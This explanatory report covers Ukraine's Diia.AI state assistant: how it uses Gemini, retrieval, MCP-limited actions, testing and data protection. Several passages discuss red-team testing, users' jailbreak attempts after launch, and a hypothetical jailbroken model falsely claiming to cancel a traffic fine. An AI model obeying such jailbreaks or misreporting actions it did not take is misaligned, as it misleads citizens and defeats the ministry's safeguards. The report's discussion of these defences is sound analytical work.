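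Diia.AI may later run on Siaivo, a Ukrainian language model that the ministry is developing with the telecom company Kyivstar. The minister, Oksana Ferchuk, said in an interview summarised by InternetUA in August that Siaivo would become the basis for future services, including Diia.AI. Her team planned to finish a test version by the end of 2026 and open it to users and developers in January 2027. Google would still have some influence, because Siaivo's developers are adapting Gemma 3, a Google model that others can download and modify, but the state could run Siaivo on its own servers. ZN.UA, citing Reuters, reported in July that the ministry would give preference to models of this kind.

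### Fine-tuning or retrieval

The published accounts differ on how Gemini gets its information about Diia. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries on the assistant in its online catalogue of government AI projects, *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) and *Diia.AI* (2026). Both describe Gemini 2.0 Flash as "fine-tuned" on Ukraine's digital infrastructure. Ovcharenko and Korovin write about retrieval and guardrails, and neither mentions fine-tuning in the abstract of his talk.

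Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. For Diia.AI, developers might collect thousands of questions about public services and write a good answer to each. They would then adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers it uses to calculate probabilities, until the good answers became more probable. This produces a separate version of the model. Retrieval changes the text the model receives with each question, without changing the weights.

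| | Fine-tuning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| What developers change | The model's weights | The texts that accompany the question |
| When a registration rule changes | They write new examples and train the model again | They replace the official text |
| When Google retires the model | They repeat the training on a newer one | They give the same texts to the newer one and test it |
| Where it helps most | Tone, format and typical ways of asking | Current facts that staff can trace to a text |

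Cristobal, who had fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash, found that his version would expire together with Google's original. He asked whether he would have to pay for the tuning again each time Google retired a model. If the ministry had fine-tuned the same model, it would have faced this problem within nine months of launch.

Ukraine's national contact point submitted both OECD entries, and their wording closely follows Fedorov's op-ed, which also has the phrase "further fine-tuned on Ukraine's internal digital infrastructure". The three texts are therefore one claim by a minister writing for a general audience, and the entries are not independent evidence for it. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of text, and "infrastructure" is an odd word for those. Fedorov may have used the phrase loosely, to mean that the team had adapted the assistant to Diia's services.

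He also writes in his op-ed that the assistant forms replies from its "entire corpus of trained knowledge". An assistant that worked only this way would be a poor choice for official advice, because its knowledge would stop at its training date. Ovcharenko was responsible for the technology and was writing for engineers, and his account fits the service's needs much better.

There is good evidence that Diia.AI uses retrieval, though all of it comes from the ministry's own staff. The team may also have fine-tuned Gemini, since the two methods can be combined and Google offers fine-tuning on Vertex AI. But nobody at the ministry has described a set of training examples or reported any improvement from it.

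### What a like or dislike changes

After each reply, users can press like or dislike and leave a comment. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine told users in July that it was "constantly training" the AI and that their ratings would help it learn faster. Digital State UA said in its notice of the portal launch that the team would use the feedback "to train the model".

Taken literally, this would mean that the ratings change Gemini's weights. Developers can do this by collecting replies that people liked and disliked and training the model to produce more like the ones they liked. Diia.AI would then have to use a fine-tuned version of Gemini, and the evidence that it does is weak. The training would also have to comply with the ministry's privacy promises. In October 2025 the ministry said that user data "is not fed into the Gemini model", and in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in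 focus* (2026) it added that the model does not store such data. Training on ratings could be consistent with these promises if staff first removed everything personal, but the ministry has not described such a process.

More likely, staff read the complaints and correct the system around the model. If several users disliked the answer about sole traders, staff could rewrite the official passage, change the instructions to Gemini, or add the question to their tests. Korovin says the ministry turned support agents into "AI trainers" and built internal tools for them. He was describing customer support more broadly, but people who have spent years answering questions about Diia would be well suited to this task.

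Under this arrangement, pressing dislike doesn't change the agent's answers until someone investigates and makes a correction.

Ratings are also a poor way to find the most serious errors. A user who receives a clear, polite list with one document missing has no reason to press dislike, and may discover the omission days later, when the chat is closed. A dislike on a voice request can mean that the recogniser mistranscribed the question or that Gemini answered the right question badly. Staff will not know which part to fix unless they can see the transcript beside the reply.

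### Errors and attacks before and after launch

In his abstract, Ovcharenko describes hallucinations as unpredictable and says the problems ranged "from the absurdly simple to the monumentally complex". These problems appeared as the team moved from a controlled demonstration to a live service connected to old state registries. The abstract does not include an example of a false answer.

According to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS*, Ovcharenko told the Lviv conference in September 2025 that the team had spent about four times as much effort on testing, including security and performance tests, as on development. The team had about 50,000 to 60,000 test messages. A red team, staff who attack their own organisation's product to find weaknesses, tried every method it knew. Ovcharenko said that very few people had experience of testing AI assistants in Ukrainian, and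 that *surzhyk* made the work harder.

A collection of 50,000 test messages is useful, especially when Google changes the model and the team has to rerun every test, but it cannot rule out rare errors. When a system passes n independent tests without a failure, statisticians can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. For 50,000 messages that limit is 0.006%, which would still allow up to 18 failures a month at 300,000 monthly requests. Diia.AI's real limit must be higher, because users ask things that testers do not think of, and the ministry has not said how many of the test messages the assistant handled correctly.

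Users began trying to make the assistant misbehave on the day it opened, according to the ministry's summary of Ovcharenko's interview. In May 2026, the day after the app launch, Borniakov, then acting minister, said that these attempts made up "a very large part" of the requests on the portal and that the team had to add another layer of protection. The attempts had become somewhat less frequent by then, according to dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, which quotes his remarks.

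That "very large part" is difficult to interpret because Borniakov did not give a count or say how the team separated attacks from ordinary questions. The article calls it "the lion's share" and describes the requests as attempts to hack the system. But Borniakov's own examples, "Give me this" and "Tell me about that", could equally come from someone curious about a new chatbot. He did not report that any attack had succeeded.

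A jailbreak is a message written to make a language model ignore its instructions. Language models are vulnerable because the developers' rules and the user's words both reach them as text, and a model cannot always tell which should have priority. A filter outside the model can stop some of these messages early, but it works less well in a language that its developers rarely tested. Apolitical reports that the ministry built protections specifically for Ukrainian, presumably for this reason. Users can always find new wording, so developers also need to limit what the agent can do if a message gets through.

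Ukraine's Ministry of Veterans Affairs reached a similar conclusion about its own chatbot, which also accepts speech. The ministry's head of digital development, whom dev.ua names as Shymansky, said his team thought about guardrails first because a chatbot on a state portal "has no right to make a mistake". Even with guardrails, no current language model can avoid mistakes entirely.

### Wrong answers on record

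No journalist or user seems to have published a documented wrong answer from Diia.AI. That is surprising given how many people have tried to break it, but it is only slight evidence of accuracy. Only the logged-in user sees each reply, and most people would need to know the rules already to notice a mistake. The ministry and its partners publish rates of resolved requests, but these do not measure accuracy, since a user can leave satisfied with a wrong answer.

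Independent researchers have tested Gemini on other subjects. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. The assistants routinely misrepresented news content in all 14 languages tested, even though they can search the web.

Diia.AI has an easier task in some ways, because the rules for registering a business change less often than the news and the ministry can choose which texts the assistant searches. The broadcasters also tested public versions of Gemini from 2025, without the ministry's instructions and filters. Their result is a reason to test Diia.AI, but it cannot be used to estimate Diia.AI's error rate.

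A similar test would not be difficult to organise. Specialists could write several hundred questions about public services, agree on the correct answers, and put each question to Diia.AI several times, both typed and spoken. The questions would need to cover less common circumstances, such as those of the 17-year-old who wants to start a business. An incomplete answer to the 17-year-old would probably cause only a delay, because the registrar would ask for the missing consent. A wrong answer about a tax deadline could cost the user money, since nobody else may check it before the deadline passes.

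## How a request becomes a document or a payment

An income certificate shows a person's income and the tax withheld from it. A bank may ask for one before it approves a loan. The figures come from a state register, and the tax service certifies them with a qualified electronic seal, a cryptographic mark that shows who issued a file and whether anyone has changed it since. People could already order the certificate on the Diia portal before Diia.AI opened, and the assistant gave them a new way to do so. According to the State Tax Service's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025), 381,500 people applied for one on the portal between January and mid-April 2025.

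### From the request to the certificate

People can also get the same income data from the tax service's website. According to *Електронний кабінет* ("Electronic account"), the service's guide to the site, they identify themselves with an electronic signature or through the state's identification system, choose the request for income data, enter the period and check the details. In Diia.AI, the user says "I need an income certificate", and the language model and fixed software, meaning ordinary program code that applies the same rules every time, have to do the rest.

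Users log in before they make a request. Valeriia Koval said in WIRED Greece's *Βαλέρια Κοβάλ* (2026) that Diia identifies people through BankID, which relies on their bank's knowledge of them, and through biometric documents, and that these methods cover 97% of adults. Fixed software handles the login without the language model. It probably doesn't check the speaker's voice either, since the ministry describes no check of who is talking. If someone leaves the portal open on a shared computer, a relative could order that person's certificate by asking for it.

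The language model then identifies what the person wants. It has to distinguish a request for the income certificate from a question about it, and from requests for other documents with similar names. Speech makes requests and questions harder to tell apart, because if the recogniser leaves out a question mark, a person who wanted advice may receive a document.

Next, the service needs the user's data. According to the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, an industry association, Diia removes names, addresses and document numbers before the request reaches the language model, and adds the user's own data afterwards, inside its own system. The association's article, *Building the Architecture of an AI-Native State*, quotes Kitsoft's managers at length. If this account is accurate, the model never chooses whom a certificate is for, so it cannot order one for the wrong person.

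Unlike the other details, the period is not in the user's account. Someone who asks on 15 July for "the last three months" could mean April to June, or mid-April to mid-July. The ministry has not said whether the model turns the phrase into dates or fixed software applies a standard period. It also has not said whether the assistant asks the user for a period when the request leaves it out.

Fixed software also queries the register and produces the document. If a language model generated the income figures, some could be made up. If the figures go straight from the register into the certificate, they are as accurate as the tax service's records, even when the assistant's spoken reply contains a mistake.

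Finally, Diia delivers the certificate to the user's account on the portal and to their email, according to Kitsoft and Koval. Fedorov described the email as a notification that the document is ready. In either case the address presumably comes from the account, so Diia could not send someone's income data to a stranger by mishearing an address.

Fedorov, Kitsoft and Koval all describe the request and then the finished certificate, without mentioning a step where the user confirms the order. The tax service's own form has one, where the applicant checks the details before sending the request.

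### Liquio and the list of permitted actions

Kitsoft credits its low-code platform, Liquio, for how quickly it connected an assistant to the portal. Its chief executive, Oleksandr Iefremov, said in GovInsider's *How low-code sets the foundation for the world’s first government AI agent* that Liquio stores every service in a standard form, so "it's clear what is the input of the service". Kitsoft says it has built more than 200 products for the government, and several of the best known run on Liquio, including eBaby for parents of newborns and the portal for veterans.

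Kitsoft added two things to Liquio. One is a service layer, software that receives a request from the assistant and starts the right service. The other is the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard for connecting language models to other software. For each service, an MCP description gives the name, the parameters it needs and the result it returns. Kitsoft has not published its descriptions, but one for the income certificate might contain the following:

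| Part of the description | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Service | Income certificate |
| First input | Taxpayer's number, which Diia takes from the account |
| Second input | First and last month of the period |
| Result | A sealed document in the user's account and an email |

The model reads the descriptions, chooses a service and returns a short structured message with the service's name and the values it has found. Fixed software checks the message before acting on it. If the period is missing, the software can reject the message and the assistant can ask for the dates. The software can also reject a period that ends before it begins.

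An agent can work without such descriptions by reading web pages and clicking buttons as a person would. This is useful on sites that offer no other means of access, but it is fragile for a public service. A new page layout can cause the agent to make mistakes, and it may not be able to determine whether the application went through. It could also press any button on the page, including one the user never mentioned.

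GovInsider reports that the agent on the portal can start only a limited set of pre-approved actions and has no direct access to the registries. This limits the damage from a jailbreak. A user might get the model to write that it has cancelled a traffic fine, but the fine remains if none of the approved actions can cancel it.

These checks cover the form of a request, not its purpose. If a user says April to June but the request is entered as March to May, the software cannot detect the error because March to May is also a valid period.

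Kitsoft's technical director, Volodymyr Sichka, says the standard architecture also makes it easier to add services, but the portal's record does not yet support this. When Diia.AI opened in September 2025, the ministry expected to add five more services soon, according to LIGA.net's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal*. Ten months later, the income certificate was still the only document in the ministry's list. In June 2026, РБК-Україна asked Koval when the portal's assistant would issue others, and she replied that the next big improvement would be voice.

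Besides a technical connection, each new service needs tests and the agreement of the agency that owns the data. These probably delay new services more than the connection does, and a standard description of the inputs doesn't help with either.

### What it can do on the portal and in the app

When Fedorov launched the assistant, he distinguished between giving advice, suggesting a service that fits someone's situation, and delivering a service in the chat. News reports often merge the three. The portal and the app have separate lists of functions, and a service on one list may be missing from the other.

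On the portal:

- 1 September 2025: income certificates, as well as advice on services and help with preparing documents. The East Europe Foundation's *AI Assistant on the Diia Portal* (2025) confirms the date.
- By the time of the GovTech Alliance's article, written after an award in November 2025: information about the user's business registration, tax group, property, land, pension and insurance record.
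- 15 July 2026: voice requests for the functions of the typed chat. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine added no new documents to the list.

In the app:

- 14 May 2026: residence certificates for adults and for children, and notices of traffic fines with a link for paying them, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine.
- 20 May 2026: a choice between accepting responsibility for a fine and appealing against it, when the car belongs to someone else. This comes from Komersant Ukrainian's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation has explained how to obtain certificates*, which retells the ministry's instructions, so the function may date from the launch.
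- 15 July 2026: bringing up a child's birth certificate, sharing a vehicle's registration document and donating to the armed forces, according to Koval's column for 24 Канал.

The functions Koval adds are the least certain part of the app's list, because she mentions them in the same passage where she says the app accepts voice requests, which is probably wrong. She may still be right about the functions, since her three examples are things people might well do in the app anyway, and the assistant would only need to open the right screen.

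Only some of these functions complete a service. The clearest example is the income certificate, which the user receives after a single request. For a residence certificate, the app first asks whom the document is for, and a parent can tick one child or several, as Dovhaniuk reports in *“Diia” launched its own AI agent in the application*. The certificate then appears in the chat, ready to download, within seconds according to Komersant Ukrainian or minutes according to the ministry.

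For a traffic fine, the assistant shows the amount and the date and details of the violation, and the driver presses a button to pay. A receipt then arrives in the chat. The ministry asks people never to type a bank card number into the chat, so the payment must take place outside the conversation with the model, although the ministry's headline phrase "traffic fine payments" could suggest that the agent handles the money.

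The assistant does less when a user asks for a criminal record extract. Koval wrote that it opens the page for ordering one. This saves the user from searching the menus, but they still have to complete the application form. She also wrote that the assistant can guide people through a form, explaining difficult terms and telling them what to press next.

The GovTech Alliance lists registering a private entrepreneur and getting an income certificate as examples of what the assistant can do through MCP. The ministry's July list, however, includes only information about an existing business, not registration. The Alliance's example may therefore describe what the connection makes possible rather than what the assistant can do now.

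### Mistakes and the confirmations that would catch them

A misheard name does little harm when the service takes the name from the user's account. Someone ordering their own income certificate could mispronounce their surname, or leave it out, and receive the same document. Whether other mistakes cause harm depends on what the user sees before the action takes effect.

| Mistake | Possible result | What would catch it |
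|---|---|---|
| The recogniser turns a question into a request | An unwanted income certificate in the user's own account | Nothing before the document arrives |
| The model chooses the wrong period | Correct figures for the wrong months | The user, if they read the certificate |
| The recogniser confuses the names of two siblings | A residence certificate for the wrong child | The list on which the parent ticks a child |
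| The model opens the income declaration instead of the certificate | The wrong form on the screen | The user, who has to check the details and send the form |
| The app shows a fine that the driver wants to dispute | The driver pays it by mistake | The details shown before the pay button |

The fourth mistake is plausible because *довідка про доходи* (income certificate) and *декларація про доходи* (income declaration) share two of their three words. A certificate only reports information the tax service already has, but the taxpayer is responsible for what is stated in a declaration. The declaration also has more safeguards. EGAP's *Tax discount now in Diia* tells users to log in with a qualified electronic signature, verify the details and click "Send data". If the assistant opened the declaration page by mistake, most people would notice before they reached the button.

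The first two mistakes do little harm, since ordering a certificate changes nothing in the register and the user can order another. The main risk is that the user forwards the wrong certificate without reading it. A bank that asked for six months of income records and received three would probably reject the application, and the applicant might lose several days.

Accepting responsibility for someone else's fine is more serious. *Це був не я* means "It wasn't me", but without *не* it means "It was me". If a driver dictates the sentence through a phone keyboard and the software misses that word, the opposite answer could appear in the chat. Komersant Ukrainian mentions the two options but not how the driver selects one. Two separate buttons would remove most of the danger, because the choice would not depend on how the model interprets a sentence.

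Donations and document sharing raise a similar problem, because the account cannot supply all the inputs. The recogniser might confuse *п'ятдесят* (50) with *п'ятсот* (500), since both begin with the same syllable. It might also write the wrong name when a driver says who should receive the vehicle's registration document. In both cases the app should show the amount or the recipient and wait for the user to approve it. Koval wrote that people can donate "instantly" and did not mention an approval step, although the user's bank may well require one.

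Suppose the assistant misunderstands 1% of 10,000 orders, and users notice 90% of the mistakes when they have to confirm a summary on the screen. This extra step would reduce wrong orders from 100 to 10 but add 10,000 taps. The ministry could reasonably skip it for a free certificate that people can order again, but leaving it out would be hard to justify for payments and legal statements.

The 90% figure is also optimistic if confirmations appear too often, because people learn to press "yes" without reading. This is a reason to save confirmations for actions that are hard to undo.

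### The Agentic State

The ministry sees Diia.AI as the start of what it calls the Agentic State. Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting minister, used the term for a model in which AI systems carry out administrative processes for citizens, according to Digital State UA's *Why Ukraine’s Agentic State Matters Beyond Ukraine*. The ministry's draft AI strategy set a target of providing all Diia services through AI agents by 2030, dev.ua reports in *“Digital” is no longer trendy, now the state must be “agentive”*.

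Officials use the birth of a child to explain two rather different ideas. Danylo Tsvok, then chief AI officer, told RBC-Ukraine in March 2026 that if someone wrote "I've had a baby", the agent would suggest the necessary paperwork and offer to apply for a baby box, a package for newborns. In the version Koval gave the same outlet in June, the process starts when the system records that the parents have registered the birth, without any message from them. The agent then works out which benefits they could receive and offers eMaliatko, a combined service for newborns.

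Tsvok's version depends on understanding what a person writes or says, while Koval's depends on access to up-to-date registry records and exact rules about who qualifies for what. Software that follows fixed rules could find the families, and a language model could then explain the offer in plain words. Officials could inspect and correct those rules more easily than a model's judgement.

Three weeks after taking office, the current minister, Oksana Ferchuk, described a plan of the second kind in an interview with Економічна правда, *Знала Арахамію ще до війни* ("I knew Arakhamia before the war"), published on 11 August 2026. She said the state already knows some things about a person, such as whether they are studying or have a particular social status, and Diia could use this to offer them programmes for which they qualify. Finance.ua's summary of the interview, *«Дія» сама пропонуватиме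 українцям доступні їм держпослуги* (2026) ("Diia itself will offer Ukrainians the services available to them"), reports that the first such service is due by the end of 2026.

Ferchuk had not decided how the offers would appear. She said ordinary push notifications can be intrusive, so the team would test other formats. The ministry then plans to assess how well the first service works and how users react to it, according to kurs.com.ua's *“Diia” will start recommending available payments, benefits and programs to Ukrainians*.

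Diia.AI already acts without being asked in one sense, because the app notifies drivers when they receive a fine. In May the ministry cited these notices when it described the assistant as proactive. A fine notice reports something that has already happened to one identifiable driver. Offering a student a grant leaves more room for error, because Diia has to combine several facts about the student and compare them with a programme's rules. Ferchuk's reference to a "first" service makes sense if she meant offers of this kind.

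In a 9 November column for РБК-Україна about her first 100 days, Ferchuk still presented the agentic state as the country's next leap. Three weeks later 24 Канал reported plans for new Diia services this winter: paying tax debts, transferring money from foreign cards and letting foreigners log in. People would use these services on their own initiative.

Supporters argue that citizens should not need to understand how the state is organised to receive something from it. Koval made this point to WIRED Greece, adding that people in difficulty have no time to collect papers or wait for weeks. Kyiv Independent's *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, which favours the model, presents it as a move from reactive bureaucracy to anticipating people's needs, and says the war has made fast action urgent. The argument is strongest for benefits that people miss because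 they have never heard of them, since better search cannot help someone who doesn't know there is anything to look for.

Critics have focused on the lack of detail. A dev.ua reporter found ambitious targets in the draft strategy but few specific steps for reaching them. Luukas Ilves, the minister's adviser on AI, said the ministry was experimenting wherever possible and would find out along the way where automation was unnecessary. That is a sensible way to develop software, but it is hard to reconcile with a target of 100%, because if some services turn out not to need an agent, the ministry will have to miss its target or build agents anyway.

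razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) asks who checks the agent's work if it makes a mistake in a certificate. Its author notes that the ministry publishes figures on users and speed but no error rate and no procedure for appealing against what the agent has done, and expects independent audits to become a political issue if the number of services grows from three to dozens. The article overstates the danger in one respect, by describing the AI as having access to personal registries. On Kitsoft's account, fixed software retrieves the data, and the model cannot alter a figure in an income certificate. But the model can still choose the wrong service or period, and the objection about error rates applies to those choices.

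Errors would be harder to see if Diia offered services that people had not asked for. If a faulty rule sent an offer to 1% of Diia's 24 million users by mistake, 240,000 people would apply for something they could not have, or waste time finding out. They would complain, and the ministry could correct the rule. People who qualified but received no offer would not know to complain, and some would assume they were not entitled to anything. Outdated records make missed offers more likely, for example when a family has fled its home and not yet registered a new address. To find these cases, the ministry would have to compare who received an offer with who qualified, using information from outside the registers that produced the offers.

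## What happens to personal data and recorded speech

When someone asks Diia.AI about their insurance record, the question passes through computers the Ukrainian state controls and others it does not. Diia's own servers handle the login and query the registry. Gemini, which writes the reply, runs in Google's cloud. The gateway, software that sits between them, hides personal data before the question leaves Diia. Spoken requests also involve ElevenLabs, whose technology produces the assistant's voice.

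A state enterprise, also called Diia, describes itself as the "Technical Administrator" of the portal in a contract for its electronic signature service (Diia, 2025). Diia.Education's *Privacy Notice* (2023), which covers a sister website, names the ministry as the "data controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The ministry probably has the same role for the portal.

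### How the gateway hides personal data

dev.ua reported in May 2026 that European partners and security experts were most afraid that Ukrainians' personal data would get into a language model and stay there forever. Borniakov, then acting minister, said the ministry could not have launched Diia.AI without software to prevent this. Officials and their partners have described what the software does in several ways:

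| Source | Date | What happens to personal data |
|---|---|---|
| *Diia AI Assistant*, the OECD entry | October 2025 | Registry data stays out of the cloud |
| GovTech Alliance | November 2025 or later | Diia removes it completely, then adds the user's data to the reply |
| The ministry | March 2026 | Gemini works only with "anonymized information" |
| Borniakov, quoted by dev.ua | May 2026 | An intermediary "encrypts" it and decodes the reply |
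| Apolitical | Undated | Diia swaps it for placeholders and restores it afterwards |

Encryption scrambles text so that nobody can read it without a secret key. Anonymisation removes everything that could link a text to a person, so that even the organisation that removed it cannot restore it. With placeholders, software replaces each personal detail with a neutral label, such as NAME_1, and keeps a private list of what the labels stand for so that it can restore the details later.

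Placeholders fit Borniakov's description best. He said the intermediary decodes the model's reply, so the process must be reversible, which rules out anonymisation in the strict sense. Encrypting the whole message would not work because a language model needs readable text to answer. Borniakov was speaking on a conference panel and used "encrypts" as shorthand. The ministry's term "anonymized" is more accurate for Google, which does not have the private list, than for Diia, which does.

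Only Apolitical explicitly mentions placeholders, and it wrote its case study with help from AI, so the case study would be weak evidence without Borniakov's account. The GovTech Alliance writes that only the essence of a request reaches Gemini, such as "the user wants to open a business". The Alliance was probably simplifying, because if this were literally true, Gemini would not receive facts that affect the answer, such as the user being 17.

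The OECD entry, which Ukraine's contact point supplied, covers less than the others. Registry data could stay out of the cloud even if a name the user typed went there. All five accounts come from the ministry, its partners or writers who relied on them, and none cites an outside test of the gateway.

### A worked example

Suppose Olena Bondar types, "I'm Olena Bondar and I think I earned 42,500 hryvnias in June. What does the register show?" The ministry has not published the gateway's labels, so this example uses invented ones.

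| Detail | What Diia holds | What Gemini receives |
|---|---|---|
| Her name | Olena Bondar | NAME_1 |
| The income she remembers | 42,500 hryvnias | AMOUNT_1 |
| The income in the register | 41,200 hryvnias | AMOUNT_2 |

Gemini receives "I'm NAME_1 and I think I earned AMOUNT_1 in June", followed by Olena's question. It can identify this as a request for income data and send a query to Diia's software. The software finds 41,200 in the tax register, adds the figure to the private list as AMOUNT_2 and sends Gemini only the label. Gemini then writes, "NAME_1, the register shows AMOUNT_2 for June." The gateway replaces both labels with the values from the private list, and Olena reads, "Olena Bondar, the register shows 41,200 hryvnias for June."

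Google's servers have now handled a question about Olena's income without receiving her name or the amount, but Gemini cannot use the numbers. It receives only two labels, so software inside Diia would have to compare the figures to check whether she remembered the right one. Software that inserts her name would also have to change its ending to fit Ukrainian grammar, because "for Olena" is *для Олени* rather than *для Олена*.

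The gateway must also find personal details before it can hide them. A ten-digit tax number is easy to find, but names are harder because many Ukrainian surnames are also ordinary words, such as *Мороз*, which means "frost". If the portal received the 300,000 requests a month that Ovcharenko expected, one in ten contained a personal detail, and the gateway missed 2% of those, 600 requests a month would reach Google with a personal detail still in them. The one in ten and the 2% are assumptions, and the ministry has not published a miss rate.

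A message can also identify someone even if it contains no name or number. If a user wrote that she is the only dentist in a particular village and that a rocket hit her house on 3 June, her neighbours would know who she is. Officials invite this kind of detail when they ask people to describe their situation.

It is safest to leave personal data out of the message. At the launch of the portal version, the East Europe Foundation told users they did not have to provide passport, banking or personal data because the assistant queries the registries itself. Olena has already logged in, so she could have asked her question without giving her name.

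The safety filter that blocks harmful requests may see messages before the gateway has hidden personal data. In *Defence-in-Depth*, the summary of a conference talk, Holomb explains that Diia's engineers built their own filter after finding ready-made ones inadequate. Small, fast models sort most of the traffic, and a language model examines only the messages that need closer analysis, because having a large model check every request would have cost too much. If the filter works on the user's original words and its language model runs outside Diia, some messages could leave Diia with names in them. Holomb does not say where that model runs. The team could avoid the problem by putting the filter after the gateway or running all of it on Diia's servers.

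### What Google may keep

The ministry and its partners describe two protections against Google. The first is the gateway, which should stop personal data from reaching Gemini. Digital State UA's *World's first national AI assistant* makes the strongest claim about this, that "no personal data is sent to Gemini". The second covers data that Google does receive. In February 2026, the ministry said that Gemini processes requests but does not store user data or use it for further training.

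The second promise matters because filters miss some personal data, as in the 600 requests in the estimate, and what they miss reaches Gemini. The ministry can inspect and repair its own gateway, but it depends on Google to delete or ignore that data.

EGAP more cautiously writes that personal data "does not enter the general Gemini model". This could be true even if Google's cloud handled some personal data for the ministry, provided Google did not use it to train the model that other customers share. Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025) quotes Fedorov as saying that combining Vertex AI with Diia's own systems keeps citizen data "depersonalized and hidden from the model". He too was talking about the model, so his remark does not rule out Google's other systems recording details such as the time and size of each request.

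### Where speech can bypass the gateway

The gateway works on text, so it cannot hide anything in a spoken request until a recogniser has transcribed it. If Olena says her name and tax number aloud and the recogniser runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives both in the recording before the gateway can replace them. If the recogniser runs on Diia's servers, the recording can stay there. The recogniser's supplier is still unconfirmed, though ElevenLabs is the most likely one.

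Transcription can also make it harder for the gateway to find personal data. A typed surname usually starts with a capital letter, which helps to distinguish the surname *Мороз* from *мороз* ("frost"), but a speech recogniser may leave out the capital. It may also write a tax number as words, which a filter that looks for ten digits in a row would miss. Developers can convert spoken numbers into digits before filtering, but they have to do this before the text leaves Diia.

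The spoken reply creates a similar problem. A synthesiser that receives AMOUNT_2 would read out the label, so the gateway has to restore the real figure first. If Olena asks about her income and hears "41,200 hryvnias", the ElevenLabs model that produces the voice has almost certainly processed that amount.

The ministry suggests checking an insurance record as one possible voice request. Some spoken replies therefore probably contain information from the user's records, unless Diia shows the record separately and the spoken reply only introduces it.

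In October 2025, nine months before voice launched, the ministry promised that it processed all sensitive information "exclusively within Diia's secure perimeter". It made this promise right after a sentence about Google. The promise could still hold if ElevenLabs' models run on servers that Diia controls, or if the assistant never speaks personal details. The July announcement does not repeat the promise or explain how it applies to speech.

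People may have to say more personal details as the assistant gains services. In May, Borniakov told the conference that people would one day be able to say "register my address" or "I want to sell my car", dev.ua reported. Diia already has a logged-in user's tax number, but the user would have to provide a new address or a buyer's name.

A recording also contains much more than words. Fifteen seconds of speech at a common quality (16,000 measurements a second, two bytes each) takes up 480,000 bytes, while the same request as text would take up a few hundred. Much of the extra information is about the speaker's voice and the room, which can suggest the person's age or whether they have been crying, and may include a relative talking in the background. Noise cancellation removes some of this, but if it runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier receives the original sound first.

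### How long recordings last and who can use them

The ministry's launch announcement does not specify where the audio goes or how long anyone keeps it. Most of ElevenLabs' *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated on 24 November, does not apply here because it excludes people who use the company's technology through a business customer. For them, ElevenLabs acts as a "data processor", handling data on the customer's behalf under its contract with that customer. The policy refers questions to the customer, which for Diia.AI presumably means the ministry or the state enterprise.

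People who use ElevenLabs directly get fewer protections than the ministry promises for Gemini. ElevenLabs stores their personal information in the United States and uses what they type, upload or say to develop its models, asking for consent where the law requires it. It keeps the data it generates about a person's voice for up to three years after their last interaction, or longer if the law requires or allows it.

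ElevenLabs may not treat Diia users this way, but these terms show what the ministry's contract needs to settle. The contract could require ElevenLabs to delete each recording as soon as the recogniser has finished, ban training on Ukrainian requests, and name the countries where the servers may be.

Whether companies train on the recordings matters particularly because the recordings would be valuable. Danylo Tsvok, the previous chief AI officer, said that companies working with the government can develop products for millions of users, according to Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. Speech companies are short of recordings of ordinary Ukrainian, especially *surzhyk* and speech in noisy rooms, and a national voice service could collect them every day. There is no evidence that ElevenLabs uses Diia.AI to collect training data. However, users have an official statement that Gemini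 does not train on their data, but no equivalent statement about the speech models.

The ministry has a reason to keep recordings, since staff investigating an answer that a user disliked could check the transcript against the audio. Developers could ask users who report a problem for permission to keep their audio, and delete all other recordings.

A voiceprint is a set of numbers describing the features of a voice, which software can use to recognise the speaker later. Diia.AI doesn't need one, because the login identifies the user and a recogniser can transcribe speech without identifying the speaker. ElevenLabs builds models of people's voices, but its policy describes this for customers who want a synthetic copy of a voice, and it may check that the voice belongs to them. Neither the ministry nor Kitsoft has announced anything to suggest that Diia.AI copies users' voices or checks whose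 they are.

However, anyone who has a recording can later use it to make a voiceprint or a synthetic copy of the voice. The ministry describes ElevenLabs as a leader in "voice generation and cloning". People can't change their voice as they would a stolen password, so how long recordings are kept matters more than whether the service makes voiceprints today.

| Question | Typed requests | Spoken requests |
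|---|---|---|
| Who outside Diia processes the request or the reply? | Google, after the gateway has hidden personal data | Google, ElevenLabs for the voice, and possibly another company for recognition |
| How long does anyone keep it? | Diia saves the chat history; the ministry has announced no time limit | Diia saves the text; the ministry has announced nothing about audio |
| Does it train a model? | The ministry says Gemini does not train on it | The ministry has made no announcement about the speech models |
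| Does anyone make a voiceprint? | Does not apply | The ministry has not said, but the service does not need one |

Until the ministry explains this, people can reduce the risk by asking general questions aloud and typing names, addresses and numbers.

### What Diia keeps and what attackers could reach

In her September 2026 interview with WIRED Greece, Valeriia Koval said the basic rule behind Diia's security is that it does not collect or store citizens' personal data on its servers. When someone opens a document, Diia sends a one-off secure request to the relevant registry, shows the information on the phone and leaves no copy in the app.

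This design limits what an attacker could steal. Someone who copied everything on Diia's servers would not get every citizen's income records, because those are in the tax service's registry. But an attacker who took control of Diia might be able to send registry requests in other people's names, so the connections to the registries need as much protection as the servers.

Koval was describing how Diia shows documents. Her rule cannot apply fully to Diia.AI, which keeps a chat history. If Olena asks about her insurance record, the reply may stay in that history. An income certificate presumably also remains in her portal account for some time. Diia might encrypt this data or delete it after a fixed period, but it has to store it for these features to work.

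Keeping the data in registries also means that Diia stops working when the registries do. Koval recalled that the state closed its registries to protect them in the first days of the full-scale Russian invasion, which made digital passports unavailable in the app just as police and soldiers were checking documents everywhere. Diia introduced a temporary identity document within days.

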